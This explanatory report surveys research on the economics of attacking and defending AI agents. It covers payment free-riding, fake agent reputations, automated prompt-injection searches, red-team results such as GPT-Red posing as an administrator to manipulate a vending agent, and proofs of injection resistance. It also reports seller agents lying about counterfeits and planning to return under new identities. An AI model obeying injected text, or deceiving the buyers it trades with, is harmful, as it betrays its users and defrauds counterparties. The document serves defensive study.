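With warranties, the average number of counterfeit sales per run fell from 45.8 to 14.0. Total sales rose, and the counterfeit share fell from about 13% to 3%. Sellers earned more and buyers were better off. The results varied widely across only five runs, though, with a standard deviation of 21.5 for counterfeit sales without warranties.

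The sellers didn't act as profit-maximizing sellers would. Buyers bought everything on offer, so a profit-maximizing seller would have lied every time in the market with only ratings. In the market with warranties, it would have offered no warranty on its false listings and still earned \$6 on each. In theory, sellers are honest only if buyers refuse claims of high quality that carry no warranty. Truthful sellers then post the deposit, which they get back, and liars can't afford to. An agent could apply the same rule to its inbox by ignoring messages from unknown senders who have posted no bond.

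Lei and colleagues then let the sellers talk to each other, and added messages about financial trouble:

| Subject of the messages | Counterfeit sales with warranties |
|---|---|
| Higher platform fees | 0.0 |
| Debt | 1.0 |
| A price war | 8.0 |

In the price-war test, sellers without warranties made 9.8 counterfeit sales, so the warranties hardly helped. Lei and colleagues suggest that a price war reduces the profit from honest sales. But the platform fixed all prices, so the messages could not have changed any seller's profit per sale. Five runs can't establish that the effect is real. If it is real, the messages alone removed most of the warranties' deterrent effect. An attacker who can plant text in a seller agent's context might do the same on purpose.

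The baseline is also uncertain. Across all three tests, sellers without warranties made fewer than ten counterfeit sales, compared with 45.8 when sellers couldn't talk to each other. The communication channel may have reduced lying more than the warranties did.

### Payment rules that remove the profit

x402 is a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase that lets an agent pay for a web service as part of its request. It had handled about 130 million transactions by May 2026. The server replies to a request with a price, and the agent sends back a signed authorisation. An intermediary checks the signature and the balance, and the payment settles on a blockchain shortly afterwards.

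*Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that agents can use a service without paying because many servers deliver it after checking a payment but before settling it. In one test on a live AI service, the researchers sent 50 requests at once against a small spending allowance. The service answered all 50 but collected only four payments, leaving about 98% of the value unpaid.

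The researchers estimate that such attacks would return 17 to 610 times their cost, depending on the model behind the service. These figures are rough because reasoning models produce hidden text that the merchant pays for but the customer never sees, and the researchers had to estimate its length from published work.

They built a defence from three sets of rules:

- Each authorisation works only once, with a cap on the total text per session and a minimum price for each token.
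- The price includes a surcharge for the hidden reasoning that a request is likely to cause.
- The server collects payment after every 1,000 tokens and stops if a payment fails, so an interrupted session costs the merchant at most a tenth of a cent.

These rules limit what an attacker can take, much as an action gate does, but they don't punish anyone. Ling and colleagues mention bonds as a possible extension but did not test them. They also suggest that servers hold back the output until the payment settles. An attacker trying to steal the output would then gain nothing, though one who only wanted to do damage could still waste the merchant's computing time.

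The surcharge can't be exact. Suppose the same visible answer can cost the merchant anything from $C_{\min}$ to $C_{\max}$, depending on the hidden reasoning. If the price $P$ depends only on the visible answer, then

$$\frac{P}{C_{\min}}\cdot\frac{C_{\max}}{P}=\frac{C_{\max}}{C_{\min}}$$

The first factor is how much the merchant overcharges for the cheapest computation, and the second is how much an attacker gains from the most expensive one. If costs range from 1 to 9 cents, a price of 3 cents makes both factors 3. Lowering the price helps the attacker, and raising it hurts honest customers. The surcharge involves the same tradeoff because it is also calculated from the visible text, so the merchant still needs the cap to limit the loss.

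With all three sets of rules in place, Ling and colleagues recorded no successful attacks in 500 trials. They infer that the true success rate is probably below 0.6%. However, 100 of the 500 requests were ordinary queries, and leaving those out raises the bound to 0.75%. The trials also excluded a flaw that lets an agent pay for one item and collect a different one of the same price, because only a change to the protocol can fix it. Ling and colleagues do not describe an attacker that adapted to the rules. They project that the attacker's return falls below its cost, but they did not measure this.

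A hijacked agent is a different problem because it pays in full, so the licence scam that Zscaler found would satisfy every one of these rules. *SoK*, a survey of blockchain payments between agents (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), lists misuse under a valid authorisation among the remaining challenges. Stopping such misuse requires either limiting whom the agent may pay or giving it a reliable way to judge strangers.

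### What the ERC-8004 registries contain

ERC-8004 is an Ethereum standard meant to help agents decide whether to trust agents they don't know. It went live in January 2026 and describes three public registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file describing its services. The reputation registry holds ratings from customers. The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work. A validator might stake its own money and repeat the work, or it might supply a cryptographic proof or a secure-hardware attestation that a computation ran correctly.

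Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no valid feedback once flagged reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
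| Median cost of manipulating a reputation | \$0.055 | \$0.0042 | \$0.0027 |

Researchers found no validation registry running on any of the three main networks, so agents had only the weakest kind of evidence about each other.

Anyone with a blockchain address can post a rating, even if they never used the agent. The software stops an agent's owner and operators from rating it, but they can use another address. Some reviewers rate from 0 to 5 and others from 0 to 100, and hundreds of entries on Base give an agent's revenue instead of a rating.

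An agent that averages all these numbers is easy to mislead. If an agent has $n$ ratings with mean $m$, a single new rating of

$$v=(n+1)\,t-n\,m$$

moves the mean to any target $t$. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring that mean down to zero. The registry accepts numbers far larger than this.

Under the standard, users of the ratings are expected to guard against fake reviews by counting only reviewers they trust, with the help of services that rate the reviewers. Xiong and colleagues found that no such services existed yet. A fixed scale would prevent a single extreme rating, but it wouldn't stop a crowd of fake reviewers who all give top marks.

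According to *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026), an attacker can fill an x402 directory with listings for fake sellers for little more than the cost of hosting.

### Stake, reputation and proof

ERC-8004 is designed for agents to rely on ratings for cheap tasks, and on stakes or proofs when more money is involved. This makes sense, because an attacker can escape a bad reputation much more easily than the loss of a deposit.

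Reputation deters only sellers who want to keep trading under the same name. When Lei and colleagues asked their GPT-4o sellers about their plans in the market with only ratings, every seller intended to exploit the end of the game, when a bad rating no longer matters. About 63% of the answers also showed that the seller intended to return under a new identity. A payment scammer with a hundred new accounts loses very little when one of them gets a bad review.

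Requiring a bond for each account makes fake identities more expensive. At \$600 per bond, a hundred accounts tie up \$60,000. But the attacker gets back every bond that nobody claims, so the number of accounts matters less than whether a judge catches them. If participants vote on disputes, an attacker can also create fake voters, unless voting requires a bond too.

Software can check a proof, so no reputation or judge is needed. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, point out that this suits tasks such as formally verified code, while open-ended research still requires a trusted agent or expensive supervision. Proofs are of limited use against injection. Secure hardware might prove that an agent ran a certain model on a certain web page, but the proof would be the same if the agent had obeyed an instruction hidden in that page.

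### Whether agents find their best strategy

A well-designed rule changes an agent's behaviour only if the agent works out which actions the rule makes profitable. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, tested this with a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Bidding exactly what the item is worth to you is a dominant strategy. If the item is worth \$30 to you, bidding \$25 when the best rival bid is \$27 misses a \$3 gain, and bidding \$35 when the best rival bid is \$33 loses you \$3. Bidding too low or too high makes no difference unless the best rival bid falls between your bid and \$30.

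They ran the auction with four older models and values between \$0 and \$49. They also tried an ascending version, in which the price rises and each bidder only decides whether to stay in. The figures are the average difference between what a model bid and what the item was worth to it:

| Model | Sealed bid | Rising price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −\$0.50 | −\$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −\$1.60 | −\$1.20 |
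| GPT-4o | −\$3.30 | −\$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −\$5.30 | −\$0.30 |

The two auctions have the same winner and the same price if everyone plays well. The second is easier because bidders can see the right choice at every step. While the price is below the item's value to a bidder, they can't lose money by staying in for now or gain any by leaving. Economists call a rule obviously strategy-proof when, at the moment of choice, the worst result of following the best strategy is at least as good as the best result of abandoning it.

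Changing only the text also helped. Laying out the possible results of a bid roughly halved the errors. In a separate test, where models ranked schools by preference, a short explanation of why honesty was safe cut the error in their rankings from 4.2% to 0.2%. Prompts that told the models to plan ahead or think about their rivals' beliefs made their choices worse overall. The models' stated reasoning in the auctions didn't improve along with their bids, so designers should check agents' behavior to see whether they have understood a rule.

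Zhu and colleagues chose models that still made mistakes, and more capable models already played close to the best strategy. The problem may therefore be limited to the small, cheap models that many companies use for routine work. But bonds are harder than these auctions because an agent has to estimate its chance of getting caught. In the reputation study, merchants still invented about half of their added claims even when the prompt explained every round that false claims would reduce their sales.

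### When a language model decides who is paid

The operator of a marketplace with thousands of small disputes would probably want a language model to judge them. The model has to read a message to decide whether it contains an injection, and the sender can tailor the message to influence that decision.

*Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) studies the same difficulty in paid advice. In its main example, several providers submit plans for moving a company's computer system. A single model could read the plans, choose a provider, decide later whether the work succeeded and set the payment. The plans should influence the choice of provider, but if a provider's plan also influences the later verdict, the provider is partly judging its own work.

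Della Penna proposes separating the company's choice from the verdict. Every plan may inform the choice, but the verdict comes from evidence that the provider's report can't affect, such as hidden tests, system logs or a later audit. Della Penna compares this to CaMeL, which keeps untrusted text from altering an agent's plan. CaMeL can exclude that text from planning entirely, whereas the company pays for advice so that it can influence the choice.

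If some influence on the verdict remains, honest advice still pays best provided that

$$\gamma>D+2L\varepsilon$$

Here $\gamma$ is how much more an honest report would earn than a dishonest one if the verdict were independent of the report. $D$ is what the adviser could gain from swaying the decision itself, $L$ is how much the payment can vary with the verdict, and $\varepsilon$ is the most the report can shift the probability of any verdict. The factor of 2 covers two equal risks, that the adviser manipulates the verdict and that it panders to a biased judge.

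Suppose $\gamma$ is \$10, $D$ is \$3 and $L$ is \$100. If the report can shift the verdict by 2 percentage points, the right side is \$7 and honesty pays. At 5 points, the right side is \$13 and honesty is no longer guaranteed to pay. Multiplying all payments by ten doesn't help at 5 points, because $\gamma$ rises to \$100 and the right side to \$103. Larger payments can outweigh an adviser's interest in the decision, but not the adviser's influence on the judge, because the value of that influence grows in proportion to the payments.

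Random audits help. If the company settles 40% of payments on evidence the report can't affect, the 5 points fall to 3, the right side falls to \$9, and honesty is again more profitable at the original prices.

The company would have to know $\varepsilon$ to choose the audit rate, but when a judge can give many different verdicts, testing it from outside can't show that its $\varepsilon$ is small. Della Penna therefore recommends building a limit on $\varepsilon$ into the judge, for example with differential privacy, which adds randomness so that no single report can change the result by much. The paper is theoretical and leaves measuring $\varepsilon$ in real systems to later work.

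## What it costs to attack a defence and to verify one

A single successful attack disproves the claim that a defence always holds. To establish the claim, someone has to rule out every attack, including those nobody has thought of yet. How much this difference matters depends on four costs, which Zscaler's licence scam illustrates:

- Finding an attack: the scammer had to write a page that made at least some agents pay.
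- Reusing it: each further agent that read the page cost the scammer nothing.
- Testing a defence: Zscaler had to run the trick on 26 models.
- Proving a property: a developer could show that an agent with a fixed list of payees never pays a stranger, whatever the page contains.

Published figures usually cover only one or two of these costs, so one paper can correctly report a few cents and another a thousand dollars.

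### Finding a working attack

Early automated searches for attacks took many attempts. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a jailbreaking method that Zou and colleagues published in 2023, typically ran for 500 steps and tried 512 candidate texts in each, or 256,000 in total. It also needed the model's weights, so attackers could run it only on models they could download.

Searches without that access now need far fewer attempts. *OTora* (2026) compares four ways to find text that diverts a shopping agent running on GPT-3.5-Turbo, a very old model. The cheapest search needed 4,310 calls and cost \$9.75, and the most expensive needed 7,830 calls and cost \$17.76. The cheapest also had the highest success rate, at 57% against 35%.

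Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, give figures for newer models. Their program can work through a catalogue of 132 ways to build an injection, or it can start from AgentDojo's fixed attack text and keep revising that. In both cases a language model writes the injections and a judge model comments on the failures. They compared AutoPI with two attackers that had trained in advance: PIMiner, which builds a library of strategies, and Climbing the Hill, which uses reinforcement learning. Each had at most the same total computing budget, including training, and attacked AgentDojo cases with the open model Qwen3.6-35B as the agent:

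| Attacker | Cases broken on the first attempt | Cases broken within the budget | GPU-seconds per attempt, with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, revising the fixed text | 10.4% | 68.2% | 0.6 |
| PIMiner | 31.9% | 57.3% | 14.5 |
| Climbing the Hill | 42.6% | 84.1% | at least 4.7 |

AutoPI's run used about 38 GPU-hours and broke roughly 650 cases, or about 3.5 GPU-minutes per broken case. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, each broken case cost about 12 cents.

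Attacks take much more effort when the model resists injection well. Using its full catalogue, AutoPI made 44,500 calls to Claude Haiku 5.5 in 97 cases and broke six of them. AgentDojo's fixed text had already broken four, so the long search added only two. AutoPI also had access to the user's request and the agent's tool calls, which a stranger would lack.

Human attackers cost more than automated ones. The prizes in the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran came to 500 dollars per challenge, which doesn't include the time of everyone who won nothing. A language model can already replace human attackers fairly well for some of the work. Wallace and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write a single attack for each scenario from the contest by Dziemian and colleagues, with no chance to practise on the target. It succeeded about as often as the human attackers had. Wallace and colleagues caution that people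 may still find kinds of attack that an automated attacker would miss.

### Reusing an attack

*AutoRISE* (2026) reports separate costs for finding attacks and reusing them, though it studies jailbreaks rather than prompt injection. Two searches cost \$116 in model calls and took about 15 hours. Trying the resulting attacks on another model cost \$1 to \$3. A jailbreak search in *AgenticRed* (2026) cost \$500 to \$1,000, mostly to rent graphics processors for five days.

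*Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which introduced PIMiner, shows that knowledge from past injections also carries over to new cases. PIMiner records which strategies worked, with examples and known failures, and loads the relevant notes for each one. With about ten queries per case, it broke 53% of 30 AgentDojo cases on GPT-5.1 and 40% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, both models from 2025. Attackers that use reinforcement learning often need tens of thousands of queries before they work well. But query counts can be misleading, since Damianakis and Psounis found that ten PIMiner attempts, at about ten thousand tokens each, can cost more than a hundred of AutoPI's.

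After training, an attacker can write each additional injection for almost nothing. *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) reports a cost of ten-thousandths of a dollar per text, excluding training and the target's model calls.

An attacker can also plant one text where many agents will read it. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tested agents that trade shares based on news. Writing and posting a false item cost less than a cent. Each fooled agent then placed trades worth about \$16,000, or 80% of the \$20,000 it could spend, in the direction the attacker chose. A second agent reading the same post would add another \$16,000 of trades at no extra cost to the attacker.

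The \$16,000 is the size of the trades, which is a poor guide to anyone's profit or loss. In a two-month simulation on past prices, victims the attacker pushed into buying ended up \$1,309 ahead on average, because most of the shares happened to rise. To profit, an attacker would need money and a brokerage account to trade ahead of the agents. Wang and Saxena estimate that this might earn about \$10 per agent.

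Most of the study's attacks were false news with no instruction in it. In the main tests, false news changed the agent's decision in 62% of trials, compared with 14% for prompt injection. An injection on a popular page would also spread its cost over the page's readers, but the success rate for false news is weak evidence of how often the injection would work.

The number of readers largely determines whether a small scam pays. Suppose an attack costs $F$ to find and nothing to reuse, and each reader yields $g$ with probability $s$. The attacker breaks even after

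$$N=\frac{F}{sg}$$

readers. If finding the attack costs \$116, a three-dollar scam that works on 1% of agents breaks even after about 3,900 of them have read the page.

### Whether cheaper AI helps attackers or testers more

Attackers and developers can rent the same models. In Majumdar and Chavan's race between the two, cheaper searching makes the attacker harder to deter. But if testing becomes cheaper by the same factor, the developer can find enough extra flaws on the same budget to keep pace. If repair becomes cheaper too, the developer pulls ahead.

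Developers also have better access to their own systems than outsiders do. While practising, GPT-Red could often see the defender's whole run and how likely the defender was to produce each token. OpenAI could then use the attacks to train the next model. Wallace and colleagues had GPT-Red attack each release from GPT-5.3 onwards, and its success rate per attempt fell with each release, to below 4% for GPT-5.6.

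This advantage belongs to companies that can afford to retrain a large model. Training GPT-Red took about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of one of OpenAI's production models. A small company that runs an open model can't respond by retraining it, and attackers can break most AgentDojo cases on such a model for cents each. The company could still afford to test its defences with the attackers' cheap tools. Researchers often haven't tested defences this way. In Wang and colleagues' survey of injection threats, 14 of 37 attack papers up to October 2025 used automated optimisation, but defence papers still relied mainly on handwritten templates.

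Automatically generated attacks can also make poor training data. Damianakis and Psounis describe a study in which researchers added such attacks to a model's training, but the attacks clustered on two templates. The success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. So far, cheaper AI seems to have helped the largest developers most. It has probably helped attackers more than it has helped companies that rely on somebody else's model and never test it.

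### What a clean test result shows

Suppose a tester makes $n$ independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate is $p$, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result at least 5% of the time satisfies $(1-p)^n=0.05$, which gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If none of $n$ attempts succeeds, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the attack success rate is below about $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 attempts without a success, or half an hour on one GPU at AutoPI's 0.6 GPU-seconds per attempt. Even then, as many as a thousand of every million attacks could succeed.

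For a fixed kind of attack, verifying a defence takes only three times as many attempts as breaking it. If the true success rate of attacks is 0.1%, an attacker needs 1,000 attempts on average and a tester needs 3,000. The attacker gains a larger advantage from being free to use texts unlike those in the test.

One result in the trading study shows how badly the bound can fail. In 108 trials, Wang and Saxena gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 false news items labelled as injections. None changed the model's decision, so the formula would put the attack's success rate below about 2.8%. They then changed only the delivery, mixing the same items into real news without the label, and the attack succeeded in 46% of trials. The trials were also not fully independent, because both tests reused 12 items on three stocks.

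An adaptive attacker deliberately changes the distribution of attacks. With Qwen3.6-35B as the agent, AgentDojo's fixed attack text succeeded in none of 41 scenarios from another benchmark, IPI Arena. AutoPI, an adaptive attack, succeeded in 14 of them, with up to 529 attempts at each.

A tester can sample each known kind of attack separately, but the number of attempts needed grows quickly. Bounding the success rate of each of AutoPI's 132 kinds of attack at 0.1% would take 396,000 attempts, or 66 GPU-hours. Real injections often combine several techniques, and testing all 8,646 pairs in the catalogue to the same bound would take about 26 million attempts and 4,300 GPU-hours. These figures assume that a tester can pool all of the agent's tasks, and the tests would not cover attacks outside the catalogue.

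An attacker that searches freely can still miss weaknesses, because it tends to settle on whatever works first. Damianakis and Psounis labelled more than 99% of Climbing the Hill's successful texts as claiming some kind of authority. If a developer fixed that weakness, this attacker's success rate might fall sharply while other weaknesses remained. They also cite a Google DeepMind test in which a general adaptive attacker broke Gemini 3.8 Flash in 40% of scenarios within 150 attempts, while an attacker restricted to faking new turns in the conversation broke it in 64%.

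They recommend that testers report which kinds of attack succeeded as well as how often. AutoPI's full search found successful attacks using 31 of the catalogue's 34 broad techniques, while no competing method used more than 22. This wider coverage is a better basis for repairing a defence, even though Climbing the Hill broke about twice as many cases.

### What a proof covers

A proof doesn't have to sample attacks. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) makes worst-case assumptions about the model: the attacker writes the untrusted text and decides which parts of it the model obeys, and when, and the model can put any data it holds into the resulting tool call. If a design is safe under these assumptions, it is safe however the injection is worded.

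Like CaMeL, the agents in the study fix a plan before they read anything untrusted, and an action gate checks each call. Dongol compares each agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and the same gate, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. Let $A(\sigma,x)$ be what the attacker sees when the user's private data is $\sigma$ and the attacker's text is $x$, and let $R(\sigma,x)$ be the same for the reference agent. Leaving aside some conditions on timing and starting states, the agent is relatively secure if

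$$A(\sigma_1,x)\neq A(\sigma_2,x)\;\Longrightarrow\;R(\sigma_1,x')\neq R(\sigma_2,x')\ \text{ for some } x'$$

In words, if an injection lets the attacker tell two versions of the user's data apart, some ordinary message must also let the attacker do so. Suppose a user tells an agent to send their calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. The condition allows an injection that extracts the calendar, because the attacker could have obtained it by asking for a meeting. It rules out an injection that extracts a password reset code, because no ordinary message would make the agent send the code.

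The definition of relative security can be too lenient. Suppose the plan lets a stranger guess a PIN and learn whether the guess was right, and an injection makes the agent send the whole PIN. The stranger could tell any two PINs apart by guessing one of them, so the agent counts as relatively secure, although one guess reveals far less than the whole PIN. Dongol also gives a stricter definition, which this agent does not meet.

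A fence is a rule that removes certain tools as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text. The main result is that a fence makes the agent relatively secure, whatever the agent's plan, if it removes every tool that an injection could call and never restores any of them. The proof assumes that each injection causes a single call, that private data doesn't affect when the model follows an injection, and that the attacker sees the contents and order of messages but not their timing.

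Dongol then worked through 25 small example agents. Ten were secure, nine leaked, and for the other six the answer depended on what the attacker could see or on how the model behaved. Most of the secure verdicts cover only the one attack in the example. These designs show how much small details matter:

| Design | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The agent gives up its sending tool before reading the email | Secure |
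| The agent gives it up after reading the email but before reading a secret | Leaks data already in memory |
| The gate allows one message, which the plan sends before reading the email | Secure |
| The gate allows one message, which the plan sends after reading the email | Leaks, because the injection can use it first |
| The user approves the use of the sending tool | Leaks |
| The user approves the exact message | Secure unless the attacker can see timing |
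| Markers tell the model not to obey untrusted text | Leaks unless the model always respects the markers |
| A separate model reads the email, and labels block private data from leaving | Secure unless refused requests are visible, but also blocks the honest reply |
| The same labels, but the plan chooses its next step from that model's answer | Leaks |

The timing leak arises when an injection tries to send a secret. The gate allows the call only if the secret matches the reply that the user approved, and the reply then goes out slightly early. An attacker who times the reply can therefore learn that it matches the secret. The last row corresponds to CaMeL's normal mode. CaMeL also has a strict mode meant to close this leak, but Dongol did not model it.

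The definition covers only leaks. An agent could pay the three dollars in Zscaler's scam and still count as secure, as long as the payment revealed nothing about the user's data. The study also leaves out groups of agents, mistakes in the plan, and tools whose answers depend on the question, such as a search engine that the attacker runs. More importantly, it leaves out agents whose model chooses each step as it goes, like those Progent protects, because they have no fixed plan to compare with.

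Passing this test also doesn't show that an agent is useful. The reference agent has the same gate, so an agent whose gate refused every call would pass.

The proofs are about 31,600 lines of Isabelle/HOL, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Dongol produced them with help from Claude Code, so cheaper AI lowers the cost of proving as well as attacking. A person must still check that the definitions describe the real system. For example, every tool call must go through the gate, and starting a new session must erase everything the model has kept from untrusted text. An agent with a long-term memory or an unmonitored browser breaks these assumptions.

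Where the assumptions hold, a developer can apply the fence result to a new plan without another proof, and new wording in an injected text does not invalidate the existing one. An attacker can also save money by reusing a text, but a new defence may stop that text. Each disproof of a failed design gives testers a ready-made test, consisting of an injected text, two versions of the private data and the observation that tells them apart.

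### Charging for every attempt

A developer could also make each attempt require more computation. In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1992), Dwork and Naor proposed that email senders do a moderately hard calculation for each message, which the recipient can check almost instantly. If the calculation takes ten seconds, someone who sends 20 emails a day hardly notices, but a spammer's computer can send at most 8,640 messages a day.

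Laurie and Clayton objected in *Proof-of-Work Proves Not to Work* (2004) that spammers can use hijacked computers to do the calculations that proof-of-work requires. They worked out how hard the puzzles would have to be to stop spam anyway. Records from a large internet provider showed that many honest senders could not have kept up their usual volume of email at that difficulty. Similarly, a bond large enough to deter attackers can drive out honest senders.

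Singh, Roy and Pushkala (2025), in *Security Without Detection*, revived the idea for small networked devices. Their gateway gives each unknown client a puzzle. It also mixes false data into its answers, pads them to use up bandwidth, and makes clients wait longer after each failure. Ignoring the padding, the attacker's cost for $N$ attempts is

$$C=N(1+\rho)\big(2^{d-1}h+\delta V\big)$$

where $\rho$ is the number of decoys per real item, $d$ the difficulty of the puzzle, $h$ the cost of one calculation, $\delta$ the delay and $V$ the value of the attacker's time.

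Singh and colleagues calculate that 10,000 attempts cost the attacker \$147 and the defender half a cent, a ratio of about 29,000 to 1. Their arithmetic is wrong. Their inputs ($\rho=0.3$, $d=20$, a delay of eight seconds and time worth \$50 an hour) give \$0.32 for the puzzles, not \$3.20, and \$1,444 for the waiting, not \$144. In their experiments on 20 devices, the average ratio was only 180 to 1, mainly because the defence cost far more to run than half a cent. Password guessing still succeeded 62% of the time.

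Nearly all of the attacker's calculated cost is the value of a person's time, but a program can wait eight seconds on thousands of connections at once while its owner does something else. If the waiting time is valued at zero, 10,000 attempts cost 32 cents, too little to deter a worthwhile attack.

### Whether injection is a one-shot attack

Singh and colleagues exclude attacks that succeed with a single message, because the costs can't add up over one message. Whether this exclusion covers prompt injection depends on how the text reaches the agent and where the attacker practised.

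An attacker who plants a prompt injection in a web page publishes the page once and waits for agents to read it, so the defender never receives a request from the attacker to charge for. A fee for publishing would do little, because the attacker could spread the fee over every agent that reads the page.

A recipient can charge a fee for each email, but the fee has to be high enough to remove the attacker's average profit per message. In the earlier marketplace example, that would take \$299, while an honest message earned only \$5. If other defences cut the attack's chance of success from 30% to 0.4%, a \$3 fee would be enough. Honest senders would still lose that fee on every message, whereas they would usually get a bond back.

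Fees work best when the attacker has to learn from the target's replies. Charging for requests also makes sense when each one uses the seller's resources, as in the x402 tests, where attackers stood to get back 17 to 610 times what they spent. But an attacker who can practise elsewhere avoids most of the fees. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red a description and a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in the simulation, GPT-Red posed as an administrator and got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. It also got the agent to order a new item worth more than \$100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order.

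An attack that works on one system doesn't always work on another with different defences. Damianakis and Psounis retried injections that had worked against Qwen3.6-35B with no added defence, once each and unchanged, on the same model behind Progent. Only 7.7% of the 351 injections worked again. Two other systems that restrict agents let through 2.6% and 8.3%, and the three defences cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent solved by 18 to 32 percentage points. The injections weren't adapted to these defences, so the rates are lower bounds. Progent's design is public, so an attacker could rehearse against a private copy, but the copy would lack any secret rules a developer had written for one company. To learn those rules, the attacker would have to probe the real agent, where each failure could lead to a fee or a closed account.
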